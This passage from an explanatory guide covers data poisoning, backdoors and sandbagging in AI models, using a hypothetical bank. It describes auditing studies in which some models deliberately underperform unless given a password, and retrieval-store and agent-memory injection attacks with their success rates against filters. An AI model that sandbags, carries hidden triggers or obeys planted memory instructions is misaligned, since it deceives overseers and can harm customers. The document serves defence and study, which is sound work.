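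The researchers also wrote the start of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model finish it. This is possible only if the firm can control how the answer begins, so they could not use it on the two GPT models. On the plain attack, the judge flagged Gemma 60% of the time and OLMo 100%, compared with 40% for the clean control. On the backdoor version, it flagged Gemma 50% of the time and OLMo 10%.

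Petri, an auditing tool that holds longer conversations with the suspect model, barely separated poisoned models from clean ones. With its default instructions, the models with the plain attack and the backdoored models both scored between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, and the clean model scored 6.4. A firm that audited only the suspect model might have read a score of 6.8 as a sign of poisoning, so it should always run the same audit on a clean model too.

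### When the auditors don't know the answer

In most of these studies, the researchers knew which models they had poisoned. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test involving the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which is like a backdoor in reverse. The other three were honest but could have distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

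The auditors first had 160 person-hours to question the models, read their answers and probe their internals. They caught one of the two cheating models, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three honest ones, so they classified one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average, and one or none right about 19% of the time. Five models are therefore too few to show that the auditors did worse than chance, but the result gives no reason to think they did better.

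Training each model on one correct answer from the test was the most useful technique. This restored the full performance of both cheating models, but it also improved some honest ones, which led to false accusations. The technique would be hard to use against an ordinary backdoor, because the bank would need a correct answer to a prompt that contained the trigger.

The bank would usually face an easier task, because the team that prepared these models was trying to fool the auditors and knew what methods to expect. In a trial round with simpler models, questioning mostly worked, but the auditors missed one of the two cheating models.

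TrojAI also tested detection software blind, running each team's detector on models the team had not seen. Reese and colleagues then took detectors built for one of three rounds of image classifiers and ran them on the other two. Several that did well on their own round did poorly on the others. A vendor's detection rate is therefore weak evidence of how well its detector will work on models unlike the ones the vendor used.

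### Deciding whether to release the model

Before testing starts, the bank should write down its tests and the results that would block release. Otherwise, staff under pressure to launch may explain away an alarm. The table gives a suggested procedure for two uses of the support model. In the low-stakes use, the model drafts replies that an employee reads before sending. In the high-stakes use, it can cancel cards by itself.

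| Test | Drafts replies for staff | Cancels cards by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 3,000 at random, plus 300 on each sensitive topic | The same, plus 3,000 requests for each action the model can take |
| Comparison with the supplier's original | Sensitive topics | All topics, and an employee reads every unexplained difference |
| Trigger scan | If the bank has the files | Required, by the bank or an outside tester |
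| Automated questioning | Direct questions, also put to a clean model | The same, plus longer audits that cover many topics |
| Blind trial of the tests | Optional | Required |

The blind trial measures how good the bank's own tests are. One employee makes 20 copies of the model, plants a different harmless backdoor in ten of them, and gives all 20 to the testers in random order. If the testers find all ten backdoors, the bank can be 95% confident that its tests catch at least 74% of backdoors of that kind. If they flag none of the other ten copies, the false-alarm rate is probably below 26%. Using adapters can keep the cost of the copies low. The bank should delete the copies afterwards so that nobody deploys one by mistake.

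For both uses, the bank should block release if it finds any phrase or topic that repeatedly causes a serious harm, such as giving a false phone number. It doesn't need to prove that an attacker was responsible. The decision is less clear when nobody can reproduce an alarm. For drafted replies, the bank can have a second person investigate and then release the model if they find nothing, since staff will still read every reply. For cancelling cards, the bank should block release until someone explains the alarm, and should also block it after a failed blind trial or if random words can jailbreak the model.

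If the supplier won't provide the files or allow an outside scan, the bank can't complete the high-stakes procedure, and an employee should approve each cancellation.

How much a clean result should reassure the bank depends mainly on whether the tests can detect the type of attack used. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has a backdoor. If its scanner catches 88% of all backdoors, a clean scan lowers that chance to 0.12%. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase but no others, and only one backdoor in ten is of that type, the chance falls only to 0.91%.

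The bank therefore shouldn't tell its directors or customers that the model has no backdoors. It could instead say: "We tested the model with this hash on December 5. The same tests found all ten planted backdoors with short fixed triggers, and found none in this model. We did not test for triggers based on meaning." The statement applies only to that version, so the bank has to repeat the tests after retraining.

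## Watching a system in use and recovering from poisoning

A clean test result applies only to the version the bank tested, and a system in use keeps taking in new data. The bank retrains its fraud model every week on recent payments. Suppose its support model also searches a store of documents before answering, and some employees use an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools and saves notes between sessions. In May 2025 guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners called for new checks every time new data or user feedback enters a model.

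| Where the new data goes | What a corrupted item can change | What ends the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new records or user feedback | The model's parameters | Returning to a clean version or repairing the model |
| Retrieval store | Answers to questions for which the system finds that document | Deleting the document and its copies |
| An agent's saved memory | Later sessions that load the entry | Deleting the entry and anything the agent built from it |

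Corruption can also spread from one of these to another. If the bank trains its support model on the model's own replies, a false phone number from a stored document can get into the parameters, and deleting the document will not remove it from there.

### Feedback and the Tay chatbot

Feedback is easiest to abuse on topics that few customers ask about. Suppose the bank adds every reply that customers rate as helpful to the next week's training data. Customers rate 2,000 replies a week as helpful, of which 30 concern stolen cards. Someone with ten accounts gets the model to repeat a false phone number in replies about stolen cards and rates 50 of those replies as helpful. They make up 2.4% of the week's examples, but 50 of the 80 about stolen cards.

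Microsoft's Tay is the best-known case of users exploiting a chatbot's openness. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) reports that the company had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the chatbot before releasing it on Twitter. Within 24 hours, a coordinated group exploited a weakness, and Tay posted offensive messages until Microsoft took it offline. The company admitted a "critical oversight" but did not explain what the weakness was.

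Vassilev and colleagues count Tay as poisoning because it updated itself from its conversations. But the technology site Neowin reported that some of the hateful posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words. Repeating a sentence requires no learning, so Tay is weaker evidence of poisoning than its reputation suggests. Copying is also easier to fix, because switching off the repeat command stops it at once, whereas a model that has learned from abuse has to be restored to an earlier version or retrained.

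### Poisoned documents in a retrieval store

A typical retrieval system converts every passage in its store into a list of numbers, does the same with the user's question, and gives the language model the closest matches. An attacker can plant a passage that resembles an expected question and states a false answer.

*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested this with 100 questions each from two standard sets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The system retrieved five passages per question. On HotpotQA, the attacker's answer appeared in 17 of the model's 100 responses before the attack, 60 with one planted passage per question and 96 with five. In all 96, at least one planted passage was enough by itself to produce the attacker's answer.

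Deleting the planted passages usually removed the false answer. With five passages planted per question, the attack had added the false answer to 90 responses on Natural Questions and 79 on HotpotQA. After the researchers deleted the passages, 87 of the 90 and 74 of the 79 no longer contained it.

Several new defences filter the passages a search returns before a language model uses them to answer. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) compares passages using a second model, looks for text designed to attract a search and deliver a false answer, and has a language model check the passages for consistency. *RAGuard* (2026) trains the search system to rank poisoned passages lower, then drops passages with unusual influence on the answer. Dahal and Xiong adapted an older method, TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious passages and compares the rest with what the language model learned in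 training.

| Defence and test | Attack success without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| *TRIS*, three question sets | 67%, 87%, 64% | 3%, 14%, 4% |
| *TRIS*, attacker with full knowledge of the search model | About 74% | 27.8% |
| *RAGuard*, 10% of the store poisoned | About 10% | None measured |
| TrustRAG, one planted passage, two question sets | 35%, 42% | 11%, 7% |

The rows come from different attacks, so they don't show which defence works best. *RAGuard* eliminated an attack that rarely succeeded even without a defence. *GuardRAG* (2026), another filter, reports average attack success rates of 0.8% to 8.0% on three question sets while keeping most of the harmless evidence.

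The weaker *TRIS* result against an informed attacker is more worrying than its average results. *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that a filter that judges only a document's wording relies on something the attacker controls. The bank also knows who uploaded each document, which is harder for an outsider to fake than its wording.

When Dahal and Xiong simply warned the model to be careful about unreliable evidence, the share of answers endorsing the false claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA with one planted passage. The way researchers count successful attacks can also hide a defense's effect. Counting every answer that contained the attacker's words made TrustRAG look useless on the same questions, with 60 such answers both before and after it was applied, but many of the answers it produced mentioned the false claim only to question or reject it. Whether TrustRAG keeps ordinary answers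 useful is unresolved, because the model used to judge answers couldn't classify 147 of its 200 answers to clean HotpotQA questions as correct or incorrect.

Some detectors look for a gap between the passages' search scores. One planted passage that scores 9 stands out from four genuine ones that score about 5, but if all five are planted and score about 9, there is no gap. This may be why, on HotpotQA, two such detectors caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage but none of the 96 that used five.

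The bank could limit each search to one passage per author. One false passage can still mislead the model, but it can't crowd out the other passages that make it look unusual. On Natural Questions, the detectors caught only about half of the successful attacks even with one planted passage, so the bank would still need to control who can upload documents. The bank should take phone numbers and fees from a fixed list instead of searching the store.

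### Instructions in an agent's memory

An agent may save a user's preferences, facts it has read, or a procedure that worked. If an attacker writes on a web page that the user prefers to skip the second login factor, the agent may need to read the page only once to save this as a real preference and act on it weeks later.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. It measured how often each agent saved the malicious entry and how often a saved entry influenced a later session. The last row below shows the product of these two rates for each kind of attack, averaged across all six.

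| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Saved the malicious entry | 34% | 67% |
| Saved entry affected a later session | 17% | 65% |
| Attack succeeded from start to finish | 5% | 43% |

Much of the difference is probably because Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw has to search for an entry. Both agents ran on the same language model, and in some tests the researchers supplied the malicious text directly instead of having the agent find it, so rates in real use could differ.

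Filters for prompt injection, which look for hidden instructions, were only partly effective. The best one caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84% of attacks that contained recognisable signs, such as an explicit command to remember something, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. Adapting the filter to memory attacks didn't help.

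Earlier work may have overstated the danger in some settings. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that a well-known attack had a reported success rate of more than 95% at planting entries in memory, but largely under idealised conditions. Defences are at an early stage, and *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) found little work on them.

Dash and colleagues recommend narrowing what an agent may save, recording where each entry came from, and checking entries before the agent uses them. They did not test these measures, but the bank can adopt simple versions. Its agent could save only preferences that an employee typed, show where each one came from, and delete entries after 90 days. No saved entry should be able to change a payment or a login rule.

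Companies already try to plant such entries for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which opened an assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded. It recommends searching email and web logs for links that lead to AI assistants and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". A match is a reason to check the saved memories of the employee involved and delete any that the employee didn't create.

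### Rules for watching the system

The bank should keep a fixed set of test questions with known answers and run it on every new version. It should also run the set daily on the live support system, since somebody can change the retrieval store without changing the model. The test should raise an alarm for even one wrong phone number but ignore a reworded greeting. The questions must stay out of the training data, or the model may learn their answers and pass the test while still failing on similar questions.

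Firms need to break down error rates by customer group. Suppose the bank confirms 8,000 frauds a month, spread evenly over 40 groups, and its model normally misses 5% of them. Poisoning then triples the misses in one group, from 10 to 30. Misses across the bank rise only from 400 to 420, which is within the normal monthly variation of about 20.

If the bank sets the alarm at 20 misses in any group, chance alone will trigger it about once every nine months, which is rare enough for the bank to investigate each time. But victims may take weeks to report a fraud, so the alarm may still come late.

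A firm that limits how much new data each source can contribute should cap the total as well as the weekly amount. With a limit of only 20 examples a week, one customer can still contribute 100 in five weeks, which was enough to plant a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. Accounts that share a device or address should count as one source, and rare topics such as stolen cards need a separate limit.

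Holding new data back gives victims time to correct the labels. Suppose customers report 60% of missed frauds within a week and 95% within four. Of every 100 missed frauds, 40 would enter training as legitimate after a one-week delay, but only five after four weeks. A longer delay also means the model learns about new scams later. The bank can reduce this problem by training immediately on frauds that an employee has confirmed and delaying only the payments that nobody has questioned.

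The joint guidance suggests that slow changes in performance are more likely to be drift, the ordinary decline of a model's performance as the world changes, and that abrupt ones are more likely to be attacks. This is a reasonable first guess but not reliable enough to close an investigation. Attacks can be gradual, as in Paladini and colleagues' study, where simulated thieves slowly shifted a fraud detector. An abrupt change can also have an innocent cause, such as a supplier switching from miles to kilometres, which the guidance lists as a source of drift.

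### Five weeks of poisoned versions

Suppose the bank retrains its fraud model from scratch every Monday on all its labelled payments and puts the new version into service that day. On Wednesday, September 30, an intruder changes the labels on 120 frauds above €5,000 to "legitimate". On Wednesday, November 4, an alarm shows that the model misses 30% of such frauds instead of 5%. The bank responds in seven steps.

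1. **Confirm the fault.** On Wednesday morning, analysts run the current version and several older ones on the same large frauds, with labels they have checked by hand. If only the newer versions fail, the cause is probably in the training and not in a new kind of scam.
2. **Switch to something safe.** Employees take over payments above €5,000. At 300 a day and five minutes each, this takes 25 hours of work, or four people. The bank doesn't have to prove an attack before doing this.
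3. **Preserve the evidence.** The bank cancels Monday's retraining, stops automatic deletion, and copies the data, saved versions and logs before anyone corrects a label. It records a hash of each copy.
4. **Trace the source.** On Thursday and Friday, investigators find the altered records and the account that changed them, then look for everything else that account touched.
5. **Choose a repair.** The bank decides whether to retrain the model or try to correct the existing one.
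6. **Retest.** The repaired model has to pass the bank's usual release tests and a new one based on this attack.
7. **Notify.** The bank tells affected customers and the labelling company, and checks on the first day whether any reporting deadline has started.

The saved versions determine how quickly the bank can return to automatic decisions.

| Version | Altered labels in its training data? | Use |
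|---|---|---|
| September 21 | No | Second fallback |
| September 28 | No | Return to service once it passes the tests |
| October 5 | Yes | Evidence only |
| October 12, 19 and 26, November 2 | Yes, and possibly frauds that earlier poisoned versions missed | Evidence only |

A bank that kept only its last five versions would have no clean one, so it should keep versions for longer than an attack might go unnoticed. For a backdoor, that could be many months. The September 28 version was also trained without examples of scams that first appeared in October, so employees should keep checking the payments most likely to involve those scams.

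Decisions from October 5 to November 4 need review, because the poisoned versions made them. At 300 a day, that is about 9,000 payments above €5,000. The bank can score them again with the September 28 version and start with those it would have blocked. If there are 270 and each takes ten minutes, the first review takes 45 hours. Decisions made between September 30 and October 5 came from a clean version, even though the altered labels were already in the database.

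Restoring the 120 labels would not fully clean the data, because some frauds that the model missed in October are now recorded as legitimate payments, and the next version would learn from them. The bank should leave the 9,000 payments out of training until it has reviewed them. If each weekly version had started from the previous one's parameters instead of from scratch, the bank would also have to restart from the September 28 version.

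### Tracing the poison

The first altered record that investigators find may not be the earliest. If they found only changes from October 14, they might wrongly assume that the October 5 and 12 versions were clean. Testing the saved versions guards against this. If the September 28 version passes and the October 5 version fails, the harmful data probably arrived between those dates. If every version after the first bad one also fails, investigators can find the first bad one among 32 in five tests by halving the range each time.

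The provenance records then show which people, accounts and scripts supplied or changed data that week. If the records don't identify the source, the bank can retrain without one supplier's data at a time and see which removal fixes the fault. This can fail if two suppliers each delivered enough poison to cause the fault on its own. The bank shouldn't train a trial model on the suspect data alone, since some backdoors work only when the training data also includes clean data.

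Vassilev and colleagues describe a more automated approach called poison forensics, which traces a model's bad output back to the training samples responsible. It needs an example of the bad behaviour, so it helps only after someone has discovered that behaviour.

Tracing a wrong answer to its source is easier in a retrieval store if the system logs which passages it used for each answer. The bank can find the false passage by removing those passages one at a time and asking the question again. It can then search the logs for every other customer who received an answer based on that passage. It should block the document containing the passage from searches but keep a copy as evidence.

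### Retraining, further training and unlearning

Retraining the model without the poisoned data is the most dependable repair if the bank can find all of it. Two other methods take less computing than retraining. The bank can train the poisoned model further on clean data, or it can use machine unlearning, which tries to make the model behave as if it had never seen certain samples.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods of removing the effects of poisoned data from a trained model, including further training on clean data. None removed every kind of poison. The tests used an image classifier and a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews. The conditions were favourable, because each method received a complete list of the poisoned samples and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training.

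The table shows the image classifier's accuracy after an attack meant to make it worse overall. The training set had 50,000 images.

| Repair | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Further training on clean data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, an unlearning method | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
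| Reversing the training steps for the poisoned images | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Further training did well here, but the last two methods left the model worse than the attack had. With ten classes, guessing would achieve 10% accuracy. Further training typically failed against targeted poisoning, however, even when overall accuracy stayed high. A bank that measured only accuracy could believe it had repaired such a model and put it back into service.

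The usual test of unlearning can mislead in the same way. Testers use a model's outputs to judge whether a particular sample was in the training data. Most of the eight methods did well on this test, but a more sensitive one showed that the poison still influenced the model. A vendor's claim that its product passes the usual test is therefore weak evidence that the product removes poison.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned samples move a model's parameters further than clean ones do, so the change is harder to undo. Poisoned samples may also move the parameters in a direction that clean data doesn't affect. Suppose a model has two parameters and clean data adjusts only the first. If poison has shifted the second, training on clean data won't move it back. The researchers found support for both ideas in simple models, which may not represent large language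 models well.

Investigators seldom have a complete list of the poisoned examples, and this weakens retraining too. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1% of the training data was manipulated. Even when the researchers had identified 80% of the manipulated samples, retraining without them failed to remove the harm. If a contractor wrote 500 poisoned examples for the bank's support model and the bank found 400, the remaining 100 could still be enough for a simple backdoor. The bank should therefore delete everything from a compromised source, including examples that look harmless.

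An unlearning method called Selective Synaptic Dampening did better with incomplete information. It weakens the parameters that matter much more to the poisoned samples than to the rest. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed a simple backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved the method in *Potion*, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Yet the original method, one of eight that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, failed to remove their subtler targeted poison. It may work best when a fixed trigger depends on a small set of parameters.

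*Position* (2026), a paper on unlearning in language models, still concludes that existing methods often leave poisoned behaviour in place, though it relies on Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments. Further training on clean data worked well for language models in one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, but in *TARE* it worked only in a way that also reduced the model's general knowledge.

Retraining is fairly clearly the better choice for the bank's own models. The bank already retrains the fraud model every week, so unlearning, which is cheaper but less reliable, would save little. It can also fine-tune the support model again from the supplier's original, without the compromised contractor's examples. Unlearning is more tempting when the poison is in the supplier's pretraining data, because repeating pretraining is very expensive. The bank can't do that repair itself, so it should switch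 to another model or have employees write the replies until the supplier can show test results for a repaired version.

When the new fraud model enters service, the bank can run the September 28 version alongside it for a month without letting the old version make decisions. An employee can then examine payments above €5,000 that only one of the two models would block. Many will involve new scams that only the new model detects, but a run of large payments that only the old model would block is a reason to stop and investigate again.
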